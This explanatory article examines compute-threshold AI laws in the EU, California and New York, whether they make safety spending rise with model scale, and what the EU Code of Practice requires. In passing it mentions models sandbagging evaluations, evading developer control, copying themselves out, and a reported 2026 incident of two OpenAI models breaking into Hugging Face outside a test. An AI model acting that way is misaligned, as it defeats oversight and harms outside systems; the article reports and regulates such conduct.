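# Compute-threshold laws and mandatory safety spending on frontier AI

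## What it means for safety spending to rise with scale

A compute-threshold law places safety duties on an AI developer once the computation used to train one of its models passes a fixed amount. The European Union and several American states have passed such laws since 2024. The duties mostly concern severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that thresholds should give regulators a view of these risks and ensure that companies "invest appropriate resources in understanding these risks". A stronger version of this hope is that safety effort would keep growing as the models do.

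### Training compute

Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Nearly all of them are floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part), so training compute is usually measured in FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.

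Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, it would take some 53,000 chips to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week, and ten times as many to reach California's threshold of 10^26. These are best-case numbers because they assume that chips run at peak speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach only 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in the main phase of training. A developer can also get a good estimate of training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold.

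Developers keep building larger models because larger models have tended to perform better. Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) falls fairly predictably as compute rises, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated that compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in score among the top performers on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50 percent to roughly 69 percent.

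The relationship between compute and capability is much weaker away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for only 32 percent of the differences in capability. The compute that a major developer needed to reach one fixed, fairly low score also fell fiftyfold over the period, so a given number of FLOP yields more capability than it used to.

Even at the largest scale, more training compute does not guarantee a better model. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which Epoch AI listed as the largest known training run. Yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Progress also sped up by a factor of two or three when "reasoning" models arrived. Epoch AI noted that several things changed in the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training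 by reward) and more computation when a model answers a question. Training-compute thresholds do not count the computation used to answer questions, so *Beyond Training* (2026) treats them as a useful pre-screen that captures little of what happens after training.

### Why legislators chose it anyway

Legislators would like to measure risk, but nobody can measure it directly in a model that does not exist yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, proposes judging any threshold by how early a company can know the quantity being measured, how easily the company can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute can be known earliest, because a developer estimates it for its budget before training starts. Test results come only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public come later still.

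The timing matters because some precautions are useless if they come late. A company that learns only after training that its model is dangerous can't go back and protect the training run from theft. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act notes that developers allocate compute up front, so a provider can tell in advance that it will cross the compute threshold. It then has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 uses similar criteria, and the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year.

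The policymakers and researchers cited here all treat compute as a rough indicator of risk. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Commission's later guidelines concede that compute is an "imperfect proxy", as the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because each of these correlations is loose, they would use a compute threshold only as a first filter and let tests of the model determine which safeguards it needs. The California working group reached a similar conclusion. A threshold used this way determines which developers must look for dangers in their models, but not how much they must spend on the search.

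### Duties without a budget

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, and developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and address catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold. Illinois also has a law for frontier developers, SB 315. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, covers all four laws in a guide for AI companies' staff.

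None of these laws sets an amount that a company must spend on safety, whether in dollars, staff or chips. The closest to a budget rule is in the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Measure 8.2 requires a company to give the people responsible for risk "appropriate resources", including money and computing power, but sets no minimum amount, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics for a framework to cover, and a spending level is not among them. The legislature's findings at the start of the act refer to developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but these findings are not binding.

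So any link between scale and spending has to be indirect, most obviously through the duties, since tests and reports cost money. But a threshold by itself raises costs only once. A developer takes on all the duties when it crosses 10^26 FLOP, and a model a hundred times larger carries the same ones. Costs keep rising beyond the threshold only if the duties become more demanding as models become more dangerous. There is some provision for this. SB 53 ties a developer's safeguards to the results of its own risk assessments, and signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. Both tie effort to assessed risk, which may or may not rise with training compute.

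Penalties could also make safety spending rise with scale. A company has reason to spend on avoiding a fine up to roughly the size of the fine times the chance of paying it, so this incentive grows with the model only if the fine or the chance of paying it does. Disclosure rules can change incentives without fines. The California working group expected that once companies had to disclose their safety practices and outsiders verified them, companies with weak practices would attract scrutiny and the rest would have a reason to compete on safety. That could raise spending well above the legal minimum, or do very little if the disclosures turn into boilerplate.

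### Safety, compliance and additional spending

Safety spending is money, staff time or compute spent on making models less dangerous, whatever the reason for it. For example, a company might spend $2 million on a red-team test, in which specialists try to get a new model to help with a biological weapon. This counts as safety spending even if the company ran the same test on its last model, before any law applied, and would have run it again anyway.

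The law then requires a published report on the test, which costs $200,000 to produce. This is compliance spending, money spent to meet a legal duty, and in this case it does not change how dangerous the model is.

Finally, the company's lawyers conclude that the law requires a second test, which checks whether the model can evade its developer's control. The test costs $1 million, which counts as both safety spending and compliance spending. It is also additional spending, meaning safety spending that would not have happened without the law.

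The company's safety spending is now $3 million, its compliance spending $1.2 million and its additional spending $1 million. If the law also requires the first test, the company can honestly report compliance costs of $3.2 million, though the law has still added only $1 million of safety work. If the company pays for the second test by cancelling a $1 million safety project that no law required, the law has added no safety spending overall.

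The gap between compliance spending and additional safety spending seems to differ by jurisdiction. California's legislature recorded in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes much of the law as codifying what those companies already claim to do. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter of the EU's code goes far beyond current industry practice. If these accounts are right, a dollar of compliance spending probably pays for more new safety work in Europe than in California.

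### Four claims in one

"Safety spending rises with scale" runs together four claims, and each needs its own test:

1. As the largest models grow, the thresholds catch more models.
2. Above the line, the law requires more effort for a larger model than for a smaller one.
3. That effort grows as fast as the developer's total investment.
4. The effort lowers risk.

Some of these can be true while others are false. Growth in the number of covered models is the easiest to expect, because the thresholds are fixed while frontier models keep using more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. But if the number of covered models rises from ten to forty and safety spending stays at $1 million per model, the industry's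 total quadruples without any model being examined more thoroughly.

It is much harder for safety spending to keep pace with investment than to grow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, according to the November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. A safety budget could double every year and still shrink quickly as a share of such spending. A company could also pass every spending test by paying for longer reports, without reducing risk.

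### Cost elasticity

Comparing growth in effort with growth in compute takes a common measure, and economists have one in elasticity. The cost elasticity is the percentage by which a cost rises when training compute rises by one percent. Between two models it is the change in the logarithm of the cost divided by the change in the logarithm of compute:

ε = log(S₂ / S₁) / log(C₂ / C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the training compute of the two models, and S₁ and S₂ are what the developer spends on each. Both models should be above the threshold, or the calculation will treat the jump in spending at the threshold as part of a gradual rise above it. The elasticity can be calculated for safety, compliance or additional spending, and there is no reason to expect the three values to be the same.

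Suppose a hypothetical developer moves from a model trained with 10^25 FLOP to one trained with 10^27, a hundredfold rise. For the first model, it spends $1 million on safety out of a total investment of $100 million, or 1 percent. If total investment rises in proportion to compute, it reaches $10 billion for the second model.

| Cost elasticity | Safety spending on the larger model | Safety's share of investment |
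|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | $10 million | 0.1% |
| 1 | $100 million | 1% |

If total spending grows in proportion to compute, a hundredfold rise in compute multiplies safety's share of spending by 100^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity of safety spending with respect to compute. The share therefore falls whenever ε is below 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, safety spending rises tenfold but its share falls by nine tenths.

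It is right to assume that investment rises in proportion to compute when the price of compute is constant. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. But chips are getting cheaper per operation. *Trends in AI* puts annual growth at 3.5-fold for training costs and fivefold for compute. At those rates, safety spending keeps a constant share of training costs if its elasticity with respect to compute is log 3.5 / log 5, or about 0.78, rather than 1. Compute rises a hundredfold in a little under three years, while training costs rise about 36-fold. The hypothetical developer's safety share would then fall from 1 percent to 0.28 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, or rise to 2.8 percent with an elasticity of 1.

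The break-even elasticity also depends on what counts as investment. According to Epoch AI, total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. With the same fivefold growth in training compute, the break-even elasticities are about 0.86 for Anthropic and 0.68 for OpenAI. These figures are rough because a company's total compute spending covers far more than one training run, but an elasticity of 0.5 is below both.

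## Which models and companies the thresholds catch

A threshold can raise safety spending only at the companies it covers, so the counting rules matter as much as the number. The EU attaches its stricter duties to individual models, while California and New York attach theirs to companies and add a revenue test. The same training run can therefore bring a start-up under the full set of duties in the EU but only the lighter ones in California.

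### How a model enters the EU's stricter tier

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also decide to put a model in the tier, whatever its training compute.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these rules. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather does not count. The rules have no revenue test, and they apply to developers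 based outside Europe once their models are on the EU market.

A provider must estimate its compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and include the estimate and the method used. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total, even after release, because the Commission treats all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. A model first trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore exceed the threshold a year later through further training.

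### What counts toward 10^25

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, which is training material that another model has produced. Compute used to generate discarded data also counts, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

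A provider can work out the total from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the fraction of that peak they actually reach. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, for 30 days at 35 percent of peak:

C = 10,000 × 2,592,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 ≈ 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

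That is 10 percent short of the threshold, and four more days of training would put the model over it. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so the true total might already be about 1.17 × 10^25.

The compute count excludes some large items. It leaves out model evaluations and red-teaming, so safety testing can't push a model over the threshold. It also leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments. If a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, the smaller model's count doesn't include the compute that went into the larger one.

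Companies that modify someone else's model face a different test. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. For an original at 10^25 FLOP, the modifier reaches this point at about 3.3 × 10^24. For an original at 10^27, it takes 3.3 × 10^26, or 33 times as much compute as would bring a newly trained model into the stricter tier. The Commission's reasoning is that any given modification takes more compute on a model with more parameters, and that the test should treat small and large models equally. That's fair to the modifiers, but it leaves them the most room with the largest models. (A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original's compute has to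 use the 3.3 × 10^24 figure for any systemic-risk model.)

### Contesting the presumption, and designation below the line

When a provider notifies the European Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The duties apply while the Commission reviews the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end then, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

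This right becomes more useful over time, because the Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level while the most advanced models keep improving. A provider whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2023, when few models were much larger. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model took 10^27 FLOP would find it much harder to make that case.

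The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the tier. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include compute, benchmark results and the number of users. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025) that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models until August 2026, when its full investigative powers were due to begin. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

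### California and New York

Under SB 53's definition of a frontier model, the 10^26 operations include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the EU guidelines, the definition does not mention synthetic data.

A frontier developer is a company that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or has started training one and intends to use that many. It can qualify without releasing a model. Only the company's own compute counts, so a small company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model seems to fall outside the law unless its own training also exceeds 10^26 operations.

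The $500 million revenue test, which makes a company a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties, counts the revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same test. An earlier version of the California bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and an earlier New York bill used a spending test instead, which required more than $5 million spent on training a single model and more than $100 million on training overall.

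The choice between revenue and spending matters most for a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. Suppose such a company raises $5 billion from investors and spends $1 billion of it training a model with 10^27 FLOP. It would easily have met New York's spending test, but it isn't a large frontier developer under the current laws. A company with $20 billion in sales also falls outside the definition if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

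California has no equivalent of the EU's procedure for contesting the presumption or of its power to designate smaller models. In its annual review, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to enact.

### A fixed number and a moving frontier

The largest known model in 2023 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the EU's threshold. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold. As the largest training runs grow and the threshold stays fixed, more of the smaller models behind them also cross it.

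Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to be easier to project than the number of models. Historical data on training suggested that this compute would grow 6.3-fold a year, and a separate analysis of chip supply and use suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which yields about 4.1-fold. They assigned 40 percent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

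Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and 8.6 percent to models in the next tenfold band down. They calculated the number of models in each band from the band's compute and the size of its models. Several inputs were uncertain, such as the largest run's share of compute, so they drew these at random from plausible ranges to get a spread of results.

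A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projected the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then estimated how many other models would come close to it.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
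| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch AI's extend from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off and three models a year use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. In the aggressive one, a single computing cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030 and more than 50 models use that much compute.

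Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many smaller ones, so they probably undercount models far behind the frontier. The forecasts also include models that may never reach the European or American market. Later evidence on growth looks closer to Kumar and Manning's lower input. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 3.4-fold figure is based on the assumption that the stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year and that AI developers would use a rising share of it.

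The number of models now above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is hard to determine. Epoch AI's published list has 33, but it runs only to about the middle of 2025. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI could not confidently rule out another 22 models that it believed were below the threshold. Where developers disclose too little, it often infers compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. When it tested this method on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. An exact count would require the developers' own figures.

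Neither the EU nor California has a second, higher threshold, and much of the growth in coverage will come from models trained with far less compute than the largest ones. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028 to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. A threshold set relative to the largest run would therefore catch a fairly steady number of models, and regulators could concentrate on those.

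### What training compute leaves out

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticized the EU's compute thresholds as one-dimensional and a significant departure from the AI Act's original, technology-neutral design. The practical worry is that models can become more capable, and their developers much larger, without a matching rise in the compute counted toward the thresholds.

A fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models partly because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell fiftyfold. If the same fall held at the threshold, a developer could by 2025 have used only 2 × 10^23 FLOP to match a 2022 model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Gains at the frontier may well have been different, but any gain weakens a fixed threshold.

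Distillation can widen the gap. Suppose a developer has a model with 400 billion parameters that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The developer uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the new ones, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the smaller model's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, even though some of its training data came from a model trained with ten times the threshold.

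A model can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when it answers, which does not count toward the threshold. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below 10^25 FLOP. Yet o4-mini is far better at mathematics and programming than the original GPT-4, which was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training compute is also a poor guide to the size of a developer's research program. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on the final training of released models with their total spending on research compute. The final runs took 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, the last two being much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to things such as experiments and unreleased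 models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly 35 times as much as MiniMax spent over a year.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of actual operations, because they tend to use chips more efficiently than experiments do. Some of the computing behind the remaining spending, such as generating synthetic data, also counts toward the EU's total. Still, a developer could double its research computing without adding to the total for its next model. If final runs are taking a shrinking share of compute, the forecasts of model counts are likely to be too high.

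Heim and Koessler reply that compute only has to work as a first filter. That defense is reasonable if something later corrects the filter's mistakes. In the EU, a provider whose harmless model crosses the threshold can contest its classification, and has both the information and the motive to do so. The opposite mistake is harder to correct, because a provider below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission. Officials or the scientific panel must discover for themselves that a distilled or reasoning model belongs in the stricter tier. California offers neither correction, so a model's classification under the compute threshold is final.

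### Staying just below the line

There is no public evidence that any developer has deliberately stopped just short of a threshold, though a sharp threshold gives them a reason to. Epoch AI mentions a few models slightly below 10^25 FLOP, including Meta's video generator Movie Gen and the Chinese language model Yi Lightning, but doesn't suggest that their developers were avoiding the rules. Meta also trained a model well above that threshold, Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Six models on Epoch AI's list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to aim just above it.

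This is weak evidence that developers aren't avoiding the EU's duties, because the models on the list came out before those duties took effect in August 2025. The estimates are also too rough to reveal a cluster of models at, say, 9 × 10^24, since Epoch AI considers even its "confident" entries accurate only to within a factor of three. Developers could also avoid the duties by distilling a smaller model or keeping a large one out of Europe, and neither would produce a cluster below the threshold. Kumar and Manning say the rules could make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds.

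### Whether to raise the EU's number

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not reopen the main law. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to catch models above a certain level of danger. But the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests that it is meant to catch the most advanced models, in which case the growth of training runs is a reason to raise it.

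Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The French company Mistral is the only EU-based developer on Epoch AI's list, with models at about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude both. Of the 25 listed models with numerical estimates, it would cover only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

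Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety, supported both revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets providers contest it, so he presumably meant a stronger or easier version of that right. The Commission planned to brief member states on September 18, 2025, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

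The European Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note seen by MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which suggests that compute will remain the main factor in deciding which models are classed as posing that risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to changing it. It is unclear whether the review has since produced a proposal.

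## What the EU requires of models above its threshold

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure. These four duties are the same wherever the Commission sets the threshold. Evaluation must include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm), and security must cover the model's physical infrastructure. The article doesn't specify how much of this work is enough.

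*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands the four duties into ten commitments, each with detailed measures. These make up the code's Safety and Security chapter, the only one of its three chapters limited to systemic-risk models. The Commission has accepted following the chapter as an adequate way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, though doing so isn't conclusive proof.

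### Model evaluation

Every signatory must consider four risks: that its model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, that humans could lose control of it, that it could enable large cyberattacks, and that it could manipulate large populations or important decision-makers. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as harm to critical infrastructure, and analyze any it finds.

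The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended so that testers can discover abilities they weren't looking for. Testers must also bring out the model's full abilities, a process called elicitation. If criminals could plausibly retrain the model or connect it to hacking tools, testers must match what those criminals could achieve. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

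The company must normally also bring in independent evaluators. If it searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them, but it must account for the uncertainty from the missing tests when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

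### Risk assessment and mitigation

Under the code, the company identifies the risks, analyzes each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process before releasing the model, and it can release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a margin for error.

To make that judgment, the company divides each of the four main risks into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, a model might be in tier 1 if it is no more helpful than a search engine, in tier 2 if it can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, and in tier 3 if it can help an expert design a worse one. The company's safety framework then describes the safeguards needed at each tier, such as filters on the model's answers or access only for vetted users. The company must always define at least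 one tier that its model has not reached, so if the model reaches tier 3, the company has to add a tier 4.

The code relies mainly on these tiers to make safety effort rise with capability, but each company writes its own, so two companies with equally capable models could do quite different amounts of work. In October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the nonprofit research group GovAI, concluded that the existing requirements give providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document biological risks. GovAI found the results hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends tying each capability threshold to a named response.

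Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes the broader complaint that companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. That seems too strong for companies that have signed the code, because they must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks and keep track of key decisions in case it asks for them. But the AI Office still has no common standard for judging whether a company stopped testing too soon.

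Even the code's general standards depend partly on the industry. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available, and the state of the art as work that goes beyond those methods. When leading companies improve their safety work, they therefore raise the standard for every provider in the tier, whatever the size of its models.

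### Incident reporting

A company's deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of fundamental-rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

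The amount of work depends mostly on the number and severity of incidents. A small model with 100 million users could easily create more work than a much larger model with a few thousand.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while operating on their own outside a test environment. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI, as a signatory, had to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning that its models were involved. Benifei's complaint doesn't show whether OpenAI missed that deadline, because these reports are confidential and a member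 of parliament would not necessarily see one.

### Cybersecurity

A thief who copies a model's parameters can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The code therefore requires each company to set a security goal, which names the kinds of attackers that it must be able to withstand. These include insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. (The sum is the attackers' budget. The code sets no figure for the defense.)

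The company must keep a register of every copy of the model's parameters, encrypt them, run background checks on staff who can access them, and review access permissions at least every six months. It must also isolate its models to reduce the risk that one copies itself to an outside system. If a listed measure doesn't suit the company, it can substitute another that achieves the same purpose.

A company's security goal has to reflect what its current and expected models can do, and the company can phase in protections as a model becomes more capable. But a model is exempt from the whole commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. As downloadable models improve, models that companies behind the frontier once had to protect may become exempt.

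### Staff, time and computing power

Measure 8.2 is the closest the code comes to a budget rule. It calls for resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", including staff and information as well as money and computing power, but sets no amounts. In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on how companies should interpret this part of the code, but it focuses on who should be responsible for what and covers resources in less depth.

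Under the code's appendix on evaluations, evaluators need "adequate compute budgets" that let them run long tests, run several at once and repeat them. They also need enough staff, and engineers to fix bugs that could make a model look less capable than it is. The appendix gives a number only for time. Its example of adequate time is that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods, but this is not a strict minimum.

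The 20 days do not depend on the size of the model. A company could cite the same passage to defend four weeks of testing for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and for one trained with 10^27. Evaluators would probably need more computing power to run the same tests on the larger model in that time, and the company decides how much is adequate.

The AI Office can at least check what the company decided. Before releasing a model, the company must send the office a Model Report explaining how it tested the model and why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must also describe the resources that internal and external evaluators received. If companies describe these in enough detail, the AI Office could work out whether evaluation budgets are keeping up with training compute. The public might not be able to, because companies can leave this information out of the summary they publish.

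### Which tasks grow

The code's measures fall roughly into three groups, although Samwald and colleagues don't arrange them this way and some measures belong to more than one.

| Group | Main tasks | What adds to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Once per company | Write a safety framework, assign responsibility for risk, set up incident reporting, secure the company's networks | Yearly reviews of the framework, serious incidents |
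| For every model | Identify and analyze risks, run evaluations, decide whether risks are acceptable, write a Model Report, monitor the model after release | More models, major changes to a model |
| Growing with capability | Add safeguards, test whether they work, strengthen protection against theft, give risk staff and evaluators more resources | New risk tiers, more capable attackers |

Most of the code's paperwork is in the first two groups. A company that releases four systemic-risk models a year has to write four Model Reports, unless the models are so closely related that one report can cover several.

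Only the third group could increase the effort per model. Suppose a model moves from tier 1 to tier 2 for biological weapons. At tier 1, the company can argue that the model is safe because it can't give useful help. At tier 2, the company has to argue that its safeguards make the model safe, and the code requires deeper testing the more the company relies on them. The company must build filters, pay people to try to get around them, fix the weaknesses they find, and test again.

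This extra work depends on a model's capabilities, and training compute has only a small role in the code. A company may use compute to schedule quick, often automated tests during development, but it can also schedule them by time, stage of development or other means. The risk tiers must be based on what models can do.

### Lighter treatment

A company can do less work on a model if it shows that the model is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also have no reason to expect the new model to cause harm in new ways.

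The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. Where the new model qualifies, the company doesn't need outside evaluators before release or for monitoring afterward. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

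This exemption concentrates effort on models that are more capable than their predecessors. It probably helps established developers most, because a company must know the reference model well, a condition it automatically meets under the code for models it built itself. A start-up training its first systemic-risk model has no earlier one of its own to use as a reference, and its rivals are unlikely to share enough information about theirs.

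Smaller companies can write less detailed Model Reports, make one board member rather than a committee responsible for overseeing risk, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. They still have to evaluate their models and reduce the risks.

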